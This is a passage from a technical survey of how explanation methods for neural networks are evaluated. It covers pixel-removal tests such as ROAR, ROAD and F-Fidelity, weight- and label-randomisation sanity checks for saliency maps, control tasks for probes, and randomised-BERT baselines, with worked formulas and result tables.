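| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
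| Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

Removing the pixels that the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing those that SmoothGrad ranked highest often lowered it even less. When Hooker and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the plain gradient and removed the top 90% of pixels in the Birdsnap photographs, accuracy was 65.02%, almost as high as with the whole photographs.

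When applied to the plain gradient, as in the table, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than a random ranking. Like SmoothGrad, they start from a set of noisy gradient maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares each one before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the maps and −3 in the other half. SmoothGrad gives the pixel a score of 0, even though the output is sensitive to it every time, while the other two methods give it a score of 9. SmoothGrad-Squared does not appear in the original SmoothGrad paper, but it is the default in the code released with it, so some people who thought they were using SmoothGrad have probably been using the better version.

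The simpler explainers did poorly partly because of how Hooker and colleagues treated negative scores. They ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so removing the top 90% left the pixels with the most negative scores in place, even though a large negative gradient means that the output is very sensitive to the pixel. When they squared the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of the score regardless of sign, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop went from doing worse than a random ranking to doing slightly better. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's original saliency map also used the sizes of the derivatives. Squaring alone does not explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

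The amount removed also matters. Hooker and colleagues write that the three simpler explainers did worse than random at every level, but in their figures Guided Backprop did slightly better than random on all three collections when only the top 10% was removed. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy fell to 58.47% with Guided Backprop and 60.11% with a random ranking. People who look at a heatmap mostly notice the brightest few percent of it, so the results for 10% may be more relevant to them than the results for 90%. At 10%, the advantage of the better explainers varies between collections. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.35% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 72.65% with a random ranking, but on Birdsnap the figures were 42.88% and 60.11%.

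### What beating a random guess shows

A random ranking contains no information about the network. If an explainer's ranking does contain information about which pixels the network needs, removing its top pixels should do more damage, on average, than removing the same number at random. If it doesn't, the test provides no evidence that the ranking is informative. A good ranking must therefore do better than a random one on this test.

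Beating a random choice of inputs is not sufficient to show that an explanation is correct, because a ranking can do so without any connection to the network. For example, a person could draw a box around the main object in most photographs. Removing the pixels in the box would probably hurt most classifiers more than removing random pixels, but the box would be the same for every classifier, so it would not explain any of them.

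Besides a random ranking, Hooker and colleagues included a second control, the Sobel edge filter, a fixed formula that highlights places where brightness changes sharply. An edge map traces the outlines of objects, so it can easily be mistaken for an explanation, but the formula doesn't use the network. An explainer that beats a random ranking but not the edge filter may have found only edges. The edge filter did worse than random at the 90% level on all three collections, and the three simpler explainers still lost to it. Researchers can also check more directly whether an explainer depends on the network by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones.

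Removing single pixels at random may also be too weak a baseline. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a missing pixel can be estimated from those around it, and random removal leaves some neighbours almost everywhere. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other explainers removed pixels spread over the image. Some of these two methods' advantage could come from removing pixels in clumps, whatever the clumps contain. Removing random patches of about the same size as the clumps would be a fairer comparison.

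The necessary condition also assumes that the test is sound. If some fault in the test keeps accuracy high after the right pixels are gone, a good explainer can lose to a guess. Critics of ROAR have found several faults of this kind. (A different line of work proves that some explanations cannot beat a guess under any test.)

### The retrained network is a different network

The explainer describes the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of new ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not drop, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

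The last possibility is a serious problem because it can make a correct explanation look worthless. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, so an explainer that ranks the tag first is correct. But if a researcher removes the tag from every photograph and trains a new classifier, it can learn to recognise the animal instead, and accuracy would hardly change.

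To deal with redundant information, Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal and look for a sharp fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed. This works if the explainer ranks all the copies highly. It doesn't help with the horse classifier, because a correct ranking puts the animal near the bottom. The animal would be among the last inputs removed, and until then a new classifier could rely on it.

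Hooker and colleagues' artificial problem has the same weakness. The 12 inputs they call uninformative contain no information about $z$, but they contain the noise $\eta$, which is about ten times as strong as the signal in the other four inputs. A linear model can use the 12 inputs to cancel that noise, which makes them suppressor variables, like the patient's age in Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example. When a tester deletes them without retraining, the noise no longer cancels and accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative inputs, because they contain signal and noise in different proportions. The quick fall in accuracy in the plain deletion test was therefore partly correct, since the fitted model did use the deleted inputs. ROAR gave the result Hooker and colleagues wanted because they had defined a good ranking by the information in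 the data.

ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels any network of this design could use than which pixels one particular network does use. Hooker and colleagues say it is unsuitable for models that ignore some of their inputs, unless the tester hides those inputs before retraining or reruns the explainer after each round. They do not think this affects deep networks, in which every input can contribute to the output. But a deep network can give an input so little weight that it effectively ignores it, as the horse network almost did with the tag.

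### When the shape of the removed region gives away the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn the answer from the pattern of missing pixels (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*).

One example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose the object fills one half of the image and the other half is plain background. A perfect explainer ranks the object's pixels first, so the tester paints that half grey. This hides the whole object, but the new network quickly learns that a grey left half means "left" and a grey right half means "right", and it reaches 100% accuracy. If the tester removes a random half of the pixels instead, enough of the object remains visible for the network to reach about 100% again, so the perfect explainer scores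 no better than a random choice of pixels.

Rong and colleagues express this as a sum. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and $x'$ the altered image. Write $I(A;B)$ for the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, which is the amount that one reveals about the other in bits. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add for someone who already has the mask, which is the only part the tester wants to measure. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image.

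In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. The remaining pixels give no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class, so the second term is 1. The grey area makes the mask visible in the image, so someone with the image learns nothing more from the mask, and the third term is 0. The total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the tester could fill the hole with background undetectably, the third term would be 1, the total would be 0, and accuracy would correctly fall to 50%.

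Real explainers leak information in this way. Rong and colleagues took masks from eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one method, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

This may explain a contradiction in Hooker and colleagues' results. They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so higher accuracy means a better ranking. They paid less attention to this version because most explainers had similar scores. The table shows the percentages for Birdsnap with explainers based on the plain gradient.

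| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 |

SmoothGrad is the worst of the three when the tester removes its top pixels and the best when the tester keeps them. If its masks reveal the class, the new network will do well in both versions, which counts against SmoothGrad when the pixels are removed and in its favour when they are kept. Signed scores could also produce this pattern, because they put the most positive and most negative pixels at opposite ends of the ranking, and either end may contain enough information to recognise a bird.

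Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by making the filled-in pixels less conspicuous. They estimate each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each neighbour that shares a side and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. Then they add a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the pattern.

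This made the results much more consistent. With a fixed filling colour, the rankings of the eight methods from the two versions of the test had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the earlier objection, because it tests the network that the explainer describes.

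The change of filling reversed some of the earlier conclusions. Among the variants of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad now came first, followed by the plain version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The last two had done very well in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. This ranking applies only to small photographs and one family of explainers, and SmoothGrad-Squared remained among the best when it was based on Guided Backprop. Still, the reversal shows that ROAR scores alone aren't enough to choose an explainer. Even when two versions of a test agree, both could be wrong because they share a fault. One obvious candidate is imperfect filling, since the neighbours of a missing pixel can reveal much of what it contained.

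### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some additional training but make it independent of the explainer. They train a copy of the network a little further on images with random pixels removed, up to 10% of each image by default. The copy learns to handle missing pixels, but it cannot learn to infer the class from their positions, because the positions are random. One copy is enough to compare every explainer, while ROAR needs new networks for each.

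The test must then stay within what the copy has learned to handle. Suppose an image has $n$ pixels and the explainer marks the top $s$ as important. Instead of removing all $s$, the tester removes a random selection from among them, of size

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ by default. A CIFAR photograph has 1,024 pixels. If the explainer marks 100 of them, the tester removes 50. If it marks 500, half would be 250, but the limit allows only 102. The tester repeats the random selection 50 times and records the average drop in accuracy. The same procedure on the pixels that the explainer did not mark gives a second score. A good explainer has a large drop for the marked pixels and a small drop for the others.

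Zheng and colleagues also checked the test on cases where they knew the right ranking of explainers. They took an explainer that they considered good and made six versions of it by mixing random noise into its scores, in steps from 0% to 100%. More noise should mean a worse explanation, so a sound test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each test did this on two collections of small photographs when it removed the most important pixels first. A score of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means exactly the reverse. The partial removal column shows an earlier method that removes a random part of the marked pixels without any additional training. LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

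| Images and explainer | Deletion test | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In two of the five cases, ROAR ranked the noisy explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, placing random maps above the Grad-CAM maps they came from. F-Fidelity was the best or equal best in every row, although a score of 0.26 is poor for a test with only six items to sort. Most of the improvement over ROAR came from partial removal. The additional training made a difference only for the two CIFAR-100 explainers that were difficult for every test. All four tests got the order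 right when the least important pixels were removed first.

For text, the deletion test did as well as the others. In experiments on the sentiment of sentences and on yes-or-no questions, it put the noisy explanations in the correct or nearly correct order. Zheng and colleagues think this is because their text models lost little accuracy when words were missing. Removing 10% of the words at random lowered one model's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%, while removing 10% of the pixels lowered an image network's from 73.23% to 41.81%. After additional training, that image network lost almost no accuracy. Before choosing a test, Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring how much accuracy a model loses when random parts of the input are missing, a check that takes very little work.

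Zheng and colleagues also use F-Fidelity to estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose an explainer ranks the pixels correctly, and the tester can remove only a fixed number of pixels from the set marked as most important. While that set contains only important pixels, every removal lowers the model's performance. Once the set grows to include unimportant pixels, some removals fall on those instead, and performance drops less. The set size at which the drop starts to shrink is therefore the size of the important region. They prove a version of this for an idealised case in which pixels fall into a few groups whose members are equally important. They also confirmed it on images of coloured digits that covered between 10% and 25% of the picture, though the change there was gradual rather than sharp.

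The check with added noise assumes that the original explanation is good, and it compares each explainer only with damaged copies of itself. A test might therefore detect noise reliably and still be wrong about which of two different explainers is more faithful. Zheng and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with a gradient saliency map. On Tiny ImageNet, removing pixels that Grad-CAM marked lowered accuracy by 0.229 on average, compared with 0.202 for the saliency map. Although nobody knew which explainer was more faithful, they take this as confirmation because they expected Grad-CAM's more focused pictures to be better, an expectation that came partly from how the pictures look.

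F-Fidelity gives a copy of the network additional training, so it also faces a milder form of the objection to ROAR: the network it tests is slightly different from the one the explainer describes. On one dataset, the additional training lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on undamaged images from 50.25% to 46.91%. Training with larger gaps makes the copy more robust, but its outputs then agree less often with the original's. Researchers can measure how much the copy differs from the original by comparing the two networks' outputs.

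### Whether fidelity scores agree with one another

Scores that all measure fidelity should rank explainers in a similar order. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied the tests that psychologists use to check the reliability of questionnaires and found that scores for saliency maps do not measure the same notion of fidelity. Chan and colleagues instead compared scores by how often each one rated a faithful explanation above a random one, which applies the random-guess test to the scores themselves.

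Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the scores measure. Comprehensiveness depends only on which features an explanation selects. Infidelity, another score that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, also takes account of the size of each attribution. For an attribution $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, it is the average of

$$\left(\phi^\top I - \left[s(x) - s(x - I)\right]\right)^2$$

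The first part is the drop in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the part in square brackets is the real drop. If two pixels have attributions of 3 and 1 and the tester lowers both by 1, the predicted drop is 4. If the real drop is 2, the squared error is 4. An explanation can select the right pixels and still have a large error because its attribution values are wrong.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) try to replace the collection of scores with a single better one. They describe current tests as fragmented, hard to calibrate and short of theory, and argue that these tests overlook the curved geometry of what a network has learned. Their score, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), uses differential geometry to measure how well an explanation is aligned with its model.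 It does not need a cut-off between important and unimportant features, so nobody has to choose how many pixels to remove. Hedström and colleagues also applied it beyond attributions, to sparse autoencoders and to explanations written by language models. GEF puts these different explainers on a common scale, but it still needs testing on cases with known answers before anyone can say that a higher score means a truer explanation.

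Much of the work on images still concerns how to fill in the parts that are removed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make the altered picture look natural, which should reduce the errors that strange inputs cause. But if a horse is removed and the field, saddle and rider remain, the generator may well paint the horse back in. The classifier's score would then stay high even though the explainer had correctly marked the horse.

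Removal tests on language models have proved less straightforward than Zheng and colleagues' results for small text models suggested. *ICE* (2026) evaluates two attribution methods on seven large language models, with four tasks in English and further tests in six other languages. Changing how words were removed changed the fidelity score by as much as 44 percentage points. Deleting words usually gave higher scores than the alternative on short texts and lower scores on long ones. In a third of the configurations, the words that the explainer selected did worse than a random choice, which the paper calls anti-faithfulness. Fidelity did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. *ICE* recommends comparing results across several ways of removing words instead of reporting a single score.

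## Randomised networks: whether an explanation changes when the learning is destroyed

An explainer might draw convincing outlines that have nothing to do with the network, as an edge filter would. To check for this, researchers destroy what the network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. They then run the explainer again on the same image and compare the two maps.

A linear model shows why the explanation should change. If $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is $(3, -1)$, which is the list of weights. Replacing the weights with 0.2 and 0.5 changes the gradient to $(0.2, 0.5)$. An explainer that returned $(3, -1)$ both times would have to get those numbers from somewhere other than the model.

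### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of this kind. In the first, they randomised a network's weights one layer after another, from the output layer down, until nothing learned remained, and computed a new map after each step. They randomised Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and pictures of clothes. Randomising a single layer and keeping the others gave similar results.

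Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original using four measures. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by score. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. One correlation kept the sign of each score, and the other ignored it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of light and dark, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four values were within 0.002 of zero.

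In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only memorise these labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Its weights are learned, but they do not reflect any real relation between images and labels. They give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

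| Explainer | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, and Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. For an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, Guided Backprop gave maps that looked the same for a trained network and for one with entirely random weights.

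Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the map's values, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Even the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure, because its SSIM stayed high, close to that of Guided Backprop.

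### How an untrained network can draw an outline

An outline can appear without any learning because some explainers multiply by the image. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies a quantity based on the gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference point. The network receives the black background of an MNIST image as zeros. If the gradient is random, the product is random along the strokes of the digit and zero elsewhere, so the shape of the digit appears in the map.

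Convolution, the operation that most image networks use, can also produce an outline. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter $w$, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up. The gradient of its output $F$ for a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

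where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 where the ReLU turns it into zero. In a uniform region, $a$ is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient.

For example, suppose part of a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and an arbitrary filter adds 2 times the left neighbour, −4 times the pixel itself and 1 times the right neighbour. The result is $2 - 4 + 1 = -1$ in the dark part, $10 - 20 + 5 = -5$ in the bright part and $2 - 20 + 5 = -13$ at the first bright pixel, so the ReLU gives zero in all these places. The result is positive only at the last dark pixel, where it is $2 - 4 + 5 = 3$. The output therefore depends only on that pixel and its two neighbours. The gradient along the row is 0, 0, 2, −4, 1, 0, 0, 0, which marks the edge even though the filter was never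 trained.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that under certain conditions Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image and gives the same result for random weights.

### Signs, black pixels and similarity measures

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replies to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which reported that Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits kept rank correlations near 1 with the original maps even as the weights became random. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, attribute this result to two choices in the analysis.

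One was to include the black pixels. Integrated Gradients always gives a score of exactly zero to a pixel that has the same value in the image and the reference point. With a black reference point, this applies to the nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image that is black, whatever the network. These shared zeros are enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are unrelated positive numbers. In large maps, the rank correlation is then about

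$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}$$

which is 0.86 when half of the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It could hardly fall further, because multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42.

The other choice was to ignore the signs. With signs, the correlation fell to zero even when the black pixels were included.

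The two groups disagree mainly about when two explanations count as the same. They largely agree on the numbers, since the later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the same fall when the signs of the scores are taken into account. The scores from Integrated Gradients clearly depend on the weights, but someone looking at a heatmap that ignores signs would see the digit whether or not the weights had been randomised. Sundararajan and Taly agree that such displays need more work, and they do not claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

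In recent work, the result of a randomisation test still depends on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier that produces its own explanation map. The maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 is the maximum, but the overlap between their highest-scoring tenths was only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and similar in size. For example, it is about 0.99 for two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar conflict for LIME. On two networks, the edge directions in LIME's maps before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86, although the ranking of the pixels changed greatly. LIME scores whole patches, whose boundaries it takes from the image.

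### When the object is the only thing in the picture

A map can also stay the same because it is correct for both the trained and the randomised network. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so both networks respond to it and a correct map highlights it in each case. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that similar maps in this situation are not evidence against the explainer. They expect the same problem with ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

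They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of training with the effect of the images. Their remedy is to average over several tasks $t$ that could include the image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If the difference is zero for one task but not for another, the explainer depends on the network.

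Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object relevant to the trained network's task. With a random network, they highlighted the two photographs alike.

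Guided Backprop is therefore not always independent of the network. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores, but the differences are large. This dependence does not make Guided Backprop useful for the children's X-rays. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map, a doctor cannot learn anything from it about what the training achieved, even if the map is correct. Guided Backprop modifies the gradient as it passes back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explainers that leave the gradient unmodified are all sensitive to random weights.

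### Noise and the order of randomisation

Guided Backprop does badly in randomisation tests but well in some removal tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the networks' scores fell. In this test, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although all three had done better in the randomisation test. Removal tests are imperfect too, but the conflict was large enough that Binder and colleagues looked for faults in the randomisation test.

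They found that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. An explainer that returned new random numbers every time would get an almost perfect score, although its maps would contain no information. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

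Randomising from the top down also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, do not respond to the pixels of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to them either, whether random or trained. A faithful explainer should then give the lake a score near zero before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into a unit, and those in one group are 10 times as large as those in the other. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives the chance that the weak group contributes more than the strong one when the strong group's contribution is positive. It is

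$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

so the regions with strong activations will usually still dominate the output.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with its original scores. Since the network still behaved much as before, a faithful explanation should have stayed much the same.

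These arguments matter most when only some of the weights are random, so they are less useful for explaining the X-ray, for which Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight. Binder and colleagues accept that destroying the weights should change an explanation, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it changes at all, not to rank explainers by how much their maps change.

### Revised tests

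Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their smooth version compares maps averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image and randomises the network from the bottom up. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

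Their efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the complexity of the map rises. To measure complexity, the tester sorts the scores into bins and computes the entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result is the relative rise:

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

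Suppose there are four bins, and the trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others. Its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map has 25% in each bin, its entropy is 1.39, which is 47% higher.

An explainer that returns only noise scores near zero on this test, because its maps are equally complex for both networks. However, the score does not depend on where the pixels are. If an explainer moved its highlight from a horse to an equally large patch of grass, the bins would contain the same numbers as before and the score would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely.

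Researchers still use both kinds of test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to explanations of satellite image classifiers. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares explanation maps for a weather model with those from five random versions of the model. It also compares the maps with the input, which can reveal whether an explainer is mostly copying the data. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and keeps the original test as one of several diagnostics.

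Despite their criticisms, Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues all accept the basic principle that an explainer must depend on the network it explains. The original warning against judging maps by eye also still holds, because an untrained network can give a convincing picture. The blanket rejection of Guided Backprop is not justified, although the method remains a poor choice for finding faults in a network from pictures of single objects.

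Passing a randomisation test is very weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both of the original tests necessary but not sufficient. The plain gradient passed both, but it did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' removal test.

### Control tasks for probes

Random comparisons also matter for probes, which predict a property from a network's activations. A probe has its own weights, so it can learn a task that the network never learned. For example, if the activations only identify each word, a powerful probe trained to label parts of speech can memorise that "horse" is a noun.

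Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can memorise. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Horse" might always belong to class 7 and "river" to class 2. A language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is

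$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe is right 97% of the time on parts of speech and 92% of the time on the random labels, so its selectivity is 5 points. Another scores 95% and 70%, so its selectivity is 25 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but it gives better evidence that the activations represent them.

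A control task changes the labels but not the network, so it tests the probe. It does not show that the network learned the information during training, because an untrained network's activations also contain information about the input. To test whether it did, researchers have to train the same kind of probe on randomised networks.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. These results arose by chance because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

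Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018. They replaced its weights with random numbers, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Then they looked for signs that the activations reflected whether a review was positive or negative. Some of the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, had a statistically significant correlation with sentiment. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

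The correlations may be false alarms like the salmon's, since the researchers tested many components across the layers. The probe probably found real information about sentiment, but that information comes from the text and not from anything the network learned. Even a random BERT gives each word its own vector, so the average of a sentence's vectors still reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" signals negative sentiment.

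Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with random guessing. A researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the trained network's. If the count is $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained network. If training made no difference, each of the $B + 1$ networks would be equally likely to have the strongest result, so the trained network would have it with probability $1/(B+1)$. If none of 99 random networks has a result as strong as the trained network's, the p-value is $(0+1)/(99+1) = 0.01$. This is the smallest p-value possible with 99 random networks, however strong the trained network's result.

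Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest p-value they could get was $1/21$, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network had matched the trained one, the p-value would have been $2/21$, or about 0.095.

They first probed BERT for sentiment again, this time with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. They also probed Pythia-160m, another small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. They randomised the network's later layers but kept its learned word vectors, which already contained some information about location. The final layers of the trained network still did better than the random ones, so training had added information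 about location beyond what the word vectors contained.

The result for sentiment does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and with only 20 random networks, BERT had to beat all of them for the result to be significant. Twenty networks are also too few to correct for testing several layers, and the salmon study showed that leaving out this correction can produce false positives. BERT has 12 layers, so a simple correction would require a p-value of $0.05/12$ (about 0.004) or less in at least one layer, which would take at least 239 random networks.

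Méloux and colleagues report that other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks with many explanation methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They say this happens because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. They consider doing better on a trained network than on a randomised one a very weak test of an explanation. A probe could pass this test by detecting information that training put into the activations, even if the network never uses that information.

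## Sparse autoencoders compared with random versions

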